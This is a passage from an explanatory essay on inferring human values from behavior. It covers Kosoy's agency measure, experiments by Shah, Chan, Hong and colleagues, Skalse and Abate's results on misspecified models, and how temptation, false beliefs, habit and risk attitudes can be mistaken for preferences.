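| The opposite of the sensible goal | 5 | 125 | −120 |

The degenerate goals score zero or less. The opposite of the sensible goal does too, because someone who is good at getting what they want is worse at getting the opposite than a very simple policy would be.

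Readers questioned this in the comments on Kosoy's original definition. One described a short wrapper program that turns any policy into the contrived goal of following that policy. The wrapper adds almost nothing to the policy's length, and the reader asked whether Kosoy was relying on this small extra length to distinguish behavior that has a goal from behavior that doesn't.

Kosoy replied that the overhead is very large by her standard, because a convincing goal should be much shorter than the policy that pursues it, and the wrapped reward is slightly longer than the policy. The reader then suggested that any way of shortening the reward would also shorten the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the goal. Kosoy agreed that this is true of wrapped rewards but not of others. Winning at chess, for example, is much easier to recognize than to achieve.

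Another reader pointed out that two different utility functions could still have the same optimal policy. Kosoy answered that a machine may only need to find behavior that serves the person's utility function, without identifying the function itself.

Kosoy's reply rules out the wrapper and the other degenerate pairs, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because her measure contains a normative assumption of its own. The measure counts skill at achieving a goal but never skill at avoiding one. Few people would object to this assumption, and it is far more effective than a preference for simplicity alone.

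Whether the measure can recognize a regular human bias is much less clear. In the earlier example of 20 decisions, "health, except donuts" scored the same as "health". Anchoring could cause the same problem, because "pay more after hearing a high number" and "pay more for chocolate that tastes better" are both short rules. Nearly everyone would call the first a mistake, but nothing in the formula obviously separates them.

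The penalty on complicated goals can also remove part of a real value. A comment on *PreDCA*, a post about an earlier version of Kosoy's plan, compares two utility functions that an average person's behavior serves about equally well. One rates keeping people's brains in vats and making them feel happy as bad, and the other, simpler one does not. If the simpler function is 10 bits shorter and the person's performance is equally hard to match on both, the weights in Kosoy's formula favor it by about 1,000 to one. People's behavior doesn't count against the simpler function, because they almost never face a choice about living in a vat. A helper that used this function and was powerful enough to offer the choice would get it badly wrong.

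### Learning the planner from data

Christiano argues that better prediction wouldn't solve the problem, because a perfectly accurate model of a person would only let a machine imitate them. To do better than the person, the machine needs to know which parts of their behavior to leave out, so Christiano calls the model of mistakes "the main affair". Machine learning usually rewards a model for accuracy, but predicting a decision accurately doesn't show which parts of it were good. Christiano thinks simple error models can work in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

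Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether an observer could learn how a person plans while making only weak assumptions. They simulated people moving around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned optimally. Others were impatient (naive or sophisticated), short-sighted, or over- or underconfident about whether their moves would succeed. Each of the six types also had a noisy version.

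The observer's planner is a neural network structured for route planning. It takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. Because the network is differentiable, the observer can calculate how a small change in any input or weight would affect the predicted actions. The observer can then hold the rewards fixed and adjust the weights until the network plans as the person does, or hold the weights fixed and adjust the rewards until the predictions match the person's behavior.

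Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. This isn't enough to infer the person's rewards, since someone who always maximizes a reward behaves exactly like someone who always minimizes its negative. They therefore tried two additional assumptions. In the first version, the observer knew the rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks, learned the planner from those, and then inferred the rewards in the other 1,000. In the second, the observer knew none of the rewards but assumed that people are close to optimal. Shah and colleagues first trained the planner network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the 8,000 policies.

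To score each method, the researchers planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

| Observer's assumption about the planner | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learned with no starting assumption | 2.6% |

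The last row is what the theorem would lead us to expect. The network with no starting assumption was better at predicting behavior. On new maps with the same rewards but different walls, it predicted 72.4 percent of the optimal agents' actions, compared with 63.6 percent for the network that started from an optimal planner. An observer choosing between them by accuracy would therefore have picked the network that inferred almost useless rewards.

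The learned planners did best when the person was both biased and noisy. For noisy, naively impatient people, the learned planner with known rewards earned 98.5 percent of the maximum, while assuming Boltzmann rationality earned 77.3 percent. For overconfident people without noise, assuming optimality earned 87.5 percent, slightly more than either learned planner. Shah and colleagues suggest that these people still ended up at the best square, which was enough to show where it was.

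Using a neural network as the planner lowered scores when the person was optimal. An exact planning algorithm that assumed optimality scored 98.1 percent, while both learned planners scored less than 90 percent. The exact algorithm also scored at least 96 percent for four of the five biased types without noise. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from approximate planning outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. That conclusion fits the people without noise better than the others. For people whose only flaw was noise, the exact algorithm scored 8.7 percent, while both learned planners scored above 91 percent.

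The study had no human participants, and few people could provide thousands of complete policies that all show the same bias. Tasks with known rewards are also hard to find for the values that matter most. Researchers can tell participants to reach a colored square, but they can't assign someone a preference between the café and the donut shop and expect the usual temptation. The more recent GRAIL (2026) also depends on examples with known goals.

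Horter and colleagues' 2026 method needs no tasks with known rewards, but it relies on a language model to judge which answers reflect a bias, and that judgment is a normative assumption. The model presumably learned what counts as a bias from human writing, so it is likely to be least reliable where people disagree, as they do about the rude chocolate seller.

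## What happens when the assumed model of error is wrong

Any assumption about how people make mistakes will be at least slightly wrong. Researchers call a mismatch between the assumed behavioral model and the person's actual behavior *misspecification*. An observer may not notice it, because they can check predictions about behavior against what people do but can't observe values directly. Steinhardt and Evans argue in an Alignment Forum post that a wrong model can therefore predict behavior well and still give the wrong values.

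In one example, someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but only if its details are right. If it wrongly predicts two days off, it gets only 98 right. Choosing the more accurate model would then mean choosing the one with the wrong values, and a helper who used it would give the person more boring tasks. The problem gets worse with longer plans, because reaching the goal is a smaller share of the behavior.

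One objection is that people work differently when they have a goal. A student who wants to pass an exam will skip chapters that aren't on it, so the right model should better predict details such as which chapters the student reads. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable but point out that models closer to the underlying mechanism don't always predict better. For example, language models that treated text as a chain of words outperformed models that used grammatical trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest judging a model mainly on the predictions most closely tied to the reward, such as what happens on day 100. But the observer can't pick out those predictions without already having some idea of what the person wants.

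The available records make this harder. A website may record a student reading course notes every night but not the exam the student was preparing for. Many records are also brief snapshots of different people. If half of the people are studying on a given evening, the two halves could have different goals, or be at different stages of pursuing the same goal.

Some mistakes come from misjudging what the person knows or what they chose to do. An observer who doesn't allow for forgetting might conclude that someone who keeps resetting their passwords likes resetting them. Software that labels actions in a video might treat a pilot's reflexive punch at an attacker as a deliberate choice.

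### Simulating biased people

With real people, researchers can't check inferred values against the true ones. Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore used simulated people in *Human irrationality*. They started from the Bellman equation, which defines optimal planning:

V(s) = max_a Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s) is the value of being in state s, P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and r is the reward for that step. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different biases.

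| Part changed | Resulting bias |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action (max) | Boltzmann-rational errors |
| Probabilities (P) | Optimism, pessimism, or a false sense of control over chance events |
| Rewards (r) | Giving losses a different weight from gains |
| Adding up rewards over time | Caring only about the most intense moment |
| Discounting or number of steps | Short-sightedness or hyperbolic discounting |

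The simulated people acted in 20 randomly generated worlds, each with ten states, two actions and 64 possible reward functions. The observer watched up to 30 steps and then assigned a probability to each reward function. Its score was the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave the true reward function, so lower is better. An observer that gives all 64 the same probability scores 4.16. One that gives the true reward function a probability of 50 percent scores 0.69, and one that gives it 0.1 percent scores 6.9.

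When the observer knew a person's bias exactly, the bias often made the person's rewards easier to infer. Every type of bias except the unequal weighting of losses and gains had at least one setting that revealed more about the rewards than perfectly rational behavior did. A rational person may act the same way under many different reward functions. For example, if the café is always the better lunch, a rational person always goes there, and the observer can't tell how much better it is. A Boltzmann-rational person with a known β sometimes goes elsewhere, and the observer can infer how much better the café is from how often that happens.

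The effect was large in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. The log loss was 0.690 when the driver planned three steps ahead but 1.383 when the driver planned seven, almost the same as the 1.386 from giving all four functions equal probability.

The benefit disappeared when the observer didn't know the bias. An observer who treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational could do worse than one who ignored their behavior and kept the original probabilities. The loss from using the wrong model was also much larger than the differences between biases when the model was right.

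In one example, a person moves through a five-by-five grid with holes to avoid and two rewards, one at the top and one at the bottom, each worth between 0 and 4. The person looks at most four steps ahead, so they see only the bottom reward and walk to it. A Boltzmann-rational person would be likely to take this route only if the bottom reward was not much smaller than the top one. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality therefore concludes that the person doesn't value the top reward much more, although the person may not have seen it.

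Suppose the observer initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the top reward is worth much more, and lowers this to 2 percent after watching the walk. If the top reward really is worth much more, watching has made the observer's estimate worse, raising its log loss from 0.69 to 3.9.

The model of error doesn't have to be perfect. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength was often much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, steep discounting and a fixed planning horizon, was also better. But these two biases have similar effects, so we can't infer much from this result about assuming a bias quite different from the person's actual one.

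### When the wrong bias is worse than noise

A version of the lunch walk shows when an explicit bias model does worse than a noise model. Suppose temptation adds T to the donut's appeal at the shop door without making it any better for the walker, and suppose β is 1. If the walker stops for a donut on eight of ten walks, then

V_donut + T − V_café = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

Suppose the real value of T is 3, so the café is better for the walker by 1.61. An observer who assumes a different T estimates a different margin.

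| Assumed temptation | Inferred advantage of the donut | Size of error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.39 | 4 |
| 0 (noise model) | 1.39 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 2 |
| 3 | −1.61 | 0 |
| 5 | −3.61 | 2 |
| 7 | −5.61 | 4 |

The error is the difference between the assumed and the real temptation. An explicit model is therefore more accurate than the noise model if it assumes any temptation between zero and twice the real amount. This fits Chan and colleagues' finding that assuming the right kind of bias helps even at the wrong strength. However, an observer who assumes a temptation of 1 still ranks the donut higher.

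Now suppose the walker isn't tempted and simply likes donuts. The noise model is right, and an observer who assumes a temptation of 3 will wrongly conclude that the walker prefers the café. Assuming a bias in the wrong direction is always worse than assuming none. An observer can reduce these risks by inferring the temptation and the values together, if some evidence separates them.

### Do small errors stay small?

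Even a good model of a person will be slightly wrong. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. They measure the model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones. They represent a reward function as a list of numbers, θ, and measure the reward error as the squared distance between the true and inferred θ.

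"On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models" proves that when actions vary continuously, a model of a person's behavior can be almost exactly right and still lead to a very large error in the inferred values. Suppose a person picks a point on a line from 0 to 1, and an observer wants to infer θ, which determines which end they favor. If θ is close to 0, they usually pick points near 0, but they are a billion times as likely as the model assumes to pick a point within a particular tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is a trillionth of the line wide, they still pick a point there less than 0.1 percent of the time, so the model is nearly right. But an observer who relies on the model and sees one of these choices will infer that θ is close to 1.

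This example is very contrived, since the model goes wrong at exactly the point the observer sees. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, and they prove a more encouraging result under a condition called strong log-concavity. For any action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downward as θ varies, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × (average divergence between the person and the model)

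Here θ* describes the true reward and θ̃ the inferred one. E averages over the data the observer might see, and the divergence is an average over the states the person visits. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is about 0.2 or less.

Hong and colleagues explain the condition with an ice cream example. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. The person with the odd habit violates the condition because the habit appears only when θ is very close to 0. Hong and colleagues admit that some ordinary navigation problems violate it too.

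They also derive limits on the divergence caused by particular biases. If the person and the model differ only in their discount factors, γ* and γ̃, it is at most

2|A|R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest possible reward. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is about 7.3. This is too loose to be of much use, since a divergence that large would mean that the person regularly did things the model considered almost impossible. The real divergence may be much smaller, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

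Their experiments were more reassuring. In one set of simulations, a person on a grid could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or continue past lava to a goal worth more. Some simulated people underestimated their chance of slipping, and others were short-sighted. Small differences between these people and the assumed model caused only small errors in the inferred value of the goal. The same was true in Lunar Lander, where the observer inferred the position of the landing pad.

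Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers then used models that mixed the imitation with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred position fell steadily as the share of imitation increased. The test favored the method because the program was trained to imitate these players, so adding more of the imitation always improved the model, while researchers who add a bias to a model may add the wrong one. The researchers also had to infer only one number.

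The theorem offers little comfort about the lunch walker who prefers the café but stops for a donut on 80 percent of walks. If the model assumes that such a person goes to the café 80 percent of the time, the divergence is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ 0.83

This is not a small error in the model, so the theorem permits a large error in the inferred preference.

### Robust to large errors but not to small ones

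Two papers by Skalse and Abate seem to disagree about how much misspecification matters. Their 2023 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, considers an observer who assumes one behavioral model while the person follows another. The observer has unlimited data and finds a reward function that explains the person's policy under the assumed model. The assumed model is robust to the difference if every reward function the observer might find is equivalent to the true one.

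Under the weaker of two standards of equivalence, two reward functions are equivalent if they have the same optimal policies. The Boltzmann model meets this standard for any person who takes every action at least occasionally but takes the best actions most often. For example, the person could choose the best of five lunches on 40 percent of days and each of the others on 15 percent, however bad some of them are. The Boltzmann model is wrong about how these errors depend on value, but an observer who assumes it still learns which lunch is best. This holds even if the person makes mistakes much more or less often than the observer expects.

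The optimality model, which assumes that people never make mistakes, isn't robust to any misspecification. An observer using this model treats every action the person takes as one of the best, so if the person's actions differ from the best ones, the observer is wrong about which actions are best.

The stronger standard requires the two reward functions to rank all policies in the same order. This matters when a helper can't find the best plan and has to choose between imperfect ones. Under this standard, the Boltzmann model is robust only to a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model only to a wrong weight on randomness.

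These standards don't distinguish between small and large errors, so *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures the distance between reward functions. The method removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, scales each reward function to the same size, and compares the results. The distance is 0 if the two functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of reward functions have a distance close to 0.5, so an inferred reward function at that distance from the true one is no better than one picked at random.

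By this measure, even a tiny change in behavior can cause the largest possible error. Suppose β is 1. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the café 50.5 percent of the time if it is worth 0.02 more than the donut, and 49.5 percent of the time if it is worth 0.02 less. These preferences are opposites, but the behavior differs by only one percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that the same problem affects every behavioral model in which small changes in reward cause small changes in behavior. Excluding reward functions with small numbers doesn't help, because adding 100 to the value of both lunches makes the numbers large without changing the choices.

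The two papers are consistent because they consider different deviations and count different things as errors.

| Source | How the person may differ from the model | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skalse and Abate, 2023 | By any amount, if the best actions remain the most common | Same optimal policies | The Boltzmann model succeeds |
| Skalse and Abate, 2023 | By any amount | Same ranking of all policies | The Boltzmann model succeeds only if just β is wrong |
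| Skalse and Abate, 2024 | By a small amount in any direction | Nearly the same ranking of policies | No guarantee |
| Hong and colleagues | By a small amount on average, with strong log-concavity | Similar reward numbers on average | The error has a limit |

If the model predicts that a person will pick the café 60 percent of the time and they pick it 99 percent of the time, the observer still gets the preference right despite the large error. But an error of one percentage point is enough for the observer to get the preference backwards if the model predicts 50.5 percent and the person picks the café 49.5 percent of the time.

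A mistake about a reward difference of 0.02 is harmless if the observer knows β, since the wrong lunch is only 0.02 worse for the person. If β is unknown, the same choices could come from someone with a β of 0.001 and lunches that differ by 20, and then the mistake would matter. It therefore makes sense to ignore the scale of the rewards when we don't know how carefully someone chooses.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues' measure of error doesn't track differences in preferences. Doubling every reward can produce a large error without changing any preference, while reversing the sign of a very small reward function produces a small error but reverses every preference. They also find strong log-concavity hard to interpret and say it isn't clear that real behavior typically satisfies it. These criticisms are fair, but Hong and colleagues' average is more relevant than a worst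 case when the observer only has to infer something like the position of a landing pad.

### A slightly wrong discount rate

The 2024 paper also shows that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor can make the inferred reward function no better than a guess. This holds for the optimal, Boltzmann-rational and maximum causal entropy models of behavior, in any environment where actions affect what happens next.

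Suppose a person can go straight home, which is worth 0, or stop at a shop. Stopping gives a reward of x immediately and y one step later, whatever they do in the meantime. The person's real values are x = 1 and y = 0, and they discount each step by 0.90. The observer correctly works out from their choices that stopping is worth 1 in total, but assumes a discount factor of 0.91, and so learns only that

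x + 0.91y = 1

The true values fit this equation, but so do x = −909 and y = 1,000. With the person's real discount factor, this second pair makes stopping worth −909 + 900 = −9. A helper who inferred the second pair, and later corrected the discount factor without changing those values, would try to keep the person away from the shop.

The example depends on rewards about a thousand times larger than the value of stopping. If the observer knew that y was between −10 and 10, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor could change the value of stopping by at most 0.1, and the helper would still choose correctly. The result is therefore a strong warning about methods that allow any reward function, but a weaker one about methods with good reasons to exclude extreme values.

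In a simple case from the 2023 paper, only one step in the environment carries any reward, so the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal and getting it wrong does no harm. More generally, Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions, but warn that the restricted set must still include the true one.

A similar problem arises when the observer is wrong about what actions do. Suppose someone on slippery ground chooses "right" and moves straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. If the straight move is worth −1 and each diagonal is worth 2, "right" is worth 1 on average. An observer who thinks the ground is firm will infer that moving straight right is worth 1. Again, a smaller mistake has the same effect only if the values are more extreme. If the chance of a diagonal move were only 2 percent, each diagonal would have to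 be worth 99.

In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) combine these results with their work on ambiguity and extend them to wider classes of policies. They think nobody will remove all misspecification, except perhaps in very narrow tasks, so researchers need to know how much they must remove. Their more recent paper on non-exponential discounting covers hyperbolic discounters and people with a fixed planning horizon. But Skalse and Abate assume there that the observer knows the discount function, and leave open what happens if the observer assumes the wrong one.

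### Consequences for the three views

Skalse and Abate's guarantee for models that treat human error as noise holds only if people take the best action more often than any other. That seems plausible when someone is trying to reach a colored square, but much less so when they are deciding whether to smoke or how much to save for retirement.

Chan and colleagues' simulations are encouraging for the explicit-bias view because a rough model of the right bias often worked well. But their simulated people had one bias each, and the observer knew which kind it was or confused it only with a similar one. An observer of real people doesn't have this advantage. The results support adding a bias to the model when there is separate evidence for it, while giving some probability to the person not having it.

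Skalse and Abate's theorems are about models that predict a policy from a reward function, so they don't apply directly to the bounded-agency view. An observer who uses Kosoy's measure can still be wrong about what the person believes their actions will do, which could distort the scores.

Kosoy's penalty for complicated goals might help with the most extreme errors. Values of −909 and 1,000 take more bits to describe than 1 and 0, so the penalty would favor the correct values in the shop example. Skalse and Abate similarly argue that a guarantee covering only simple reward functions is enough to make a good inference likely, if the true reward function is probably simple and the observer looks for a simple one. But the penalty gives much less protection against simple mistakes, such as adding an exception for donuts.

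Chan and colleagues, Hong and colleagues, and Shah and colleagues all ran experiments on simulated biased people, but none included a learner that scores goals by degree of agency. Chan and colleagues' random worlds would be a good place to test one. They have ten states and two actions, so there are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies that always take the same action in the same state. A computer could count exactly how many of these do at least as well as a simulated person's policy under each of the 64 reward functions.

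This simple count would probably not be enough. If all policies and reward functions had equal weight, the learner would favor whichever reward function made the person's policy rank highest. For the short-sighted person on the grid, that could easily be one that values the nearby reward most. The test would need to include Kosoy's penalties for program length and computing time, and check whether they correct the mistake. It would also need harder tasks, since no policy could score more than 10 bits in the simple count.

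The test should compare this learner with a Boltzmann model, an explicit model with the right bias and an explicit model with the wrong one. One useful measure would be log loss, compared with the score from ignoring the behavior. Another, used by Shah and colleagues, would be the share of the maximum true reward that a helper could earn by acting on the inferred values. The researchers should report results separately for scattered slips and for regular biases such as temptation, because the 20-decision example suggests that the learner would handle slips much better. They should also repeat the test with several programming languages to see whether the inferred values depend on the chosen measure of simplicity.

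## Which systematic errors each view mistakes for values

No experiment has tested all three views on the same set of human errors, so a comparison has to rely partly on inferences from each view's definitions. The evidence about what happens when an observer ignores a particular error is more direct. An observation that reveals one kind of mistake may be useless for detecting another. For example, telling someone that a café is open will change what they eat for lunch if they believed it was closed, but not if they ate a donut because they couldn't resist it.

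### Temptation and clicks

Recommender systems, which choose posts and videos for people, infer what their users want mostly from clicks and viewing time. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows how these inferences can be wrong even when a company only wants to please its users.

In their model, an impulsive part of the user moves on to the next post with probability p, without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, a reflective part decides. After each post, the reflective part is still interested with probability q. Each post is worth v on average while the interest lasts, and costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits the site at all, then on average

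session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each formula covers the posts the user wants to see, and the second covers the posts they scroll through after they have had enough. With v = 3 and W = 1, three feeds might compare as follows.

| Feed | p | q | Posts per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
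| Holds the user's interest for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to put down | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |

An observer who treats errors as noise would take the longer sessions as evidence that both new feeds are better than the original. An explicit bias model could include the impulsive part, but session lengths alone wouldn't show whether p or q had gone up. Kosoy's measure would be low for any goal here, because a very short program can keep scrolling.

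If the company keeps raising p, sessions grow to 15 posts and the net benefit falls to zero. If it raises p further, the user quits the site. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that this explains why some people use a site heavily and then delete their accounts.

Surveying users after each session could distinguish the two new feeds. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. They did not test this on real users.

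There is some evidence from real users that engagement and stated preferences differ. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

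People rated the tweets that Twitter had picked only 0.06 standard deviations higher, and they rated its picks of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. These differences are small, and for most tweets the engagement-based ranking did no harm by this standard. But Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with that ranking, so an observer who relied on engagement would get people's stated preferences about political tweets backwards.

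What people say they want is an imperfect standard too. Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made of the tweets each person said they wanted. It contained less hostility toward the reader's own political side, but about as much toward the other side. Readers may really want tweets that are hostile to the other side, or their answers may be biased.

Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, combine choices with ratings. They assume that each item has a lasting value u and an immediate appeal a, and that people give more weight to u when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose that u gets a quarter of the weight in choices and three quarters in ratings. If an item scores 5 for choice and 3 for rating, then

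0.25u + 0.75a = 5 and 0.75u + 0.25a = 3

so u is 2 and a is 6. The item's popularity comes mostly from its appeal.

In simulations with 1,000 users, recommendations based on this model gave users more lasting value than recommendations based on clicks or ratings alone. Anwar and colleagues also used real ratings from the website MovieLens, but they had to simulate which films people had been offered, and they assumed that temptation didn't affect the ratings. The results therefore show that the method can work if the model is right, but they provide little evidence that it is.

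One of the researchers ordered a DVD of *Lawrence of Arabia*, kept it for four months and returned it unwatched, then saw the film on a 15-hour flight. An observer who saw only the four months would conclude that the researcher didn't want to watch it. Observing what people choose without the usual temptations can correct this mistake. But a flight also removes most of the good alternatives, so a film watched there may only be better than nothing.

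Milli's 2022 thesis describes a way to interpret clicks using one action whose meaning is fairly clear, marking a tweet "See less often" on Twitter. An observer who assumes that people almost never value the tweets they mark can estimate from the rest of the data how strongly every other action indicates value. With data from millions of users, the method ranked a retweet as better evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as better evidence than a click. The assumption about "See less often" is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It could be wrong when someone marks a tweet that upset them but told them something they are glad to know.

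### Mistaking a taste for weakness of will

An observer who expects temptation can make the opposite mistake, taking someone who loves donuts for someone who prefers the café but lacks self-control. A helper who believed this would keep donuts away from a person who wants them.

Milli shows how serious this problem is, using a model by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer. Each option x has a value c(x), its worth to the person if they had committed to it in advance, and a temptation t(x). When choosing, the person picks the option with the highest c(x) + t(x).

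Suppose one person values a donut at 10 and a café lunch at 0, and nothing tempts them. Another person values the donut at 0 and the lunch at 10, but temptation adds 20 to the donut's appeal. Both choose the donut by a margin of 10. Milli proves that whatever choices a person makes, someone with the opposite ranking of the options could have made them too.

If a taste for donuts and weakness of will predict the same choices, the observer's conclusion depends on the prior, even after ten thousand observed choices. An observer who models errors only as random noise can't mistake a taste for weakness of will, because that model doesn't include temptation.

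The observer can separate the two by asking people in advance which options they want to have. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, a menu A is worth

U(A) = max[c(x) + t(x)] − max t(x)

where both maximums are over the options on the menu. The last term is a penalty for having something tempting within reach.

| Person | Café only | Both | Donut only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loves donuts, no temptation | 0 | 10 | 10 |
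| Prefers the café, gives in (donut temptation 20) | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Prefers the café, resists (donut temptation 6) | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Only the people who prefer the café would pay to take donuts off the menu. Even the one who always resists donuts would pay, because resisting is unpleasant.

The observer doesn't have to ask about every possible menu. Ten options make 1,023 menus, but a menu's value depends only on which option the person would choose from it and which is most tempting, so there are at most 55 different values. Milli gives an algorithm that uses this to learn the whole ranking, and the number of questions it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of options.

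The method assumes that people foresee their own temptation. A naive café lover would see no reason to remove the donuts, but would still pick the café if they had to choose lunch in advance. As Strack and Taubinsky's snack example showed, a choice made in advance can also differ from a later one because the person has since learned how hungry they are.

### False belief

A café lover may stop for donuts because they wrongly think the café is closed. Suppose the café lunch is worth 10, a donut is worth 0 and a wasted walk is worth −5. If the person is 90 percent sure the café is closed, walking there has an expected value of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, so they get the donut. An observer who takes the noise view and assumes the person knows the opening hours will conclude that the person prefers donuts.

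An explicit bias model can get this right if it allows for the person being wrong about the opening hours. Its inference will still be uncertain until it has evidence about what the person believes.

Kosoy's definition allows for false beliefs but penalizes them in bits. Starting from even odds, being 90 percent sure that the café is closed adds a penalty of only 0.74 bits. The penalty applies once, however many donuts the person buys. If the two tastes are equally simple and the behavior is equally hard to match under either explanation, the observer will favor a taste for donuts by less than 2 to 1. This observer is much more cautious than one who follows the noise view and grows more confident with every donut. The advantage disappears in the narrower version of the measure, which takes the person's beliefs as known.

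The simplest correction is to tell the person that the café is open. If they start going there, buying donuts was a mistake. If they keep buying donuts, the observer has ruled out this false belief as the cause, but not temptation.

### Short look-ahead

A person who doesn't think far enough ahead will pass up rewards they never considered. Under the noise view, this looks like a lack of interest in those rewards, as it did with the short-sighted walker in Chan and colleagues' grid. An explicit bias model with a planning horizon will infer the person's values more accurately, even if the horizon is slightly wrong.

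Short look-ahead and impatience may be hard to distinguish with such a model, since both lead the lunch walker to the donut. The observer could separate them by moving the café one step closer to the donut shop. A walker who looks three steps ahead can now foresee the good afternoon, so the café is worth −10 + 20 = 10 to them and they switch to it. An impatient walker with k = 1 values the café at −10/3 + 20/4 = 1.67, which is less than the 5 they get from the donut, so they still choose the donut.

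Under the bounded-agency view, short look-ahead counts against the idea that a person has a goal unless looking further would take a lot of computation, as in chess. Looking further would take the lunch walker almost no computation, so the measure would give a low score to the idea that the walker wants a good afternoon.

### Habit and addiction

Someone may keep stopping for donuts out of habit. The usual noise model infers with high confidence that the person likes donuts. Laidlaw and Dragan's version, in which errors persist over time, supports the same conclusion with less confidence. An explicit bias model can avoid this mistake only if habit is one of the biases it includes.

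Kosoy's measure is less likely to lead an observer to mistake a habit for a value. "Do what you did yesterday" is a very short program, so a person who follows it shows little agency for any goal. The observer would rightly conclude that the habit reveals little about the person's values. To learn more, the observer could wait until something interrupts the habit, such as a move to a new office with a donut shop and a café equally close to the door.

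Kleinberg and colleagues call the pull of the next post "moreishness" and distinguish it from addiction. In formal models of addictive substances, past use also changes the body, and with it the value of both using and abstaining.

Suppose a person loses 1 point of health each day they smoke, but if they quit, they lose 5 points a day for the first ten days and nothing after that. On any given day a smoker loses less by smoking, but over a year they would lose 365 points by smoking and 50 by quitting.

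If an observer's description of a person's situation leaves out past smoking, the observer will see someone who chooses to smoke every day and conclude that the person values cigarettes. All three views have this problem because it comes from the description of the situation, not the model of error. Adding past smoking to the description lets the observer account for its effects, but does not explain why the person keeps smoking. They may be impatient, look only a few days ahead, or not believe that the discomfort of quitting will end. It would help to see what people do after the discomfort has passed, although former smokers who stay away from cigarettes may also have changed in other ways.

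### Risk and loss

People often treat a small chance as if it were larger than it is, and mind losing something more than they would enjoy gaining it. Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory represents these tendencies with two changes to expected utility. It distorts each probability, and it shrinks large gains and losses relative to small ones while giving losses a separate weight.

*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik et al., 2020) compared prospect theory with the Boltzmann model. Its 30 participants imagined returning a rental car and approaching a yellow light. If they stopped, they would be late and pay a fine. If they drove on and the light turned red, they would get a $500 ticket. Stopping was the better choice when the chance of a red light was 95 percent and the worse one when it was 5 percent, but most people stopped in both cases. The two models predicted behavior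 about equally well in the high-risk case, but prospect theory did much better in the low-risk case. There, as with the lunch walker, the Boltzmann model could get no closer than an even split.

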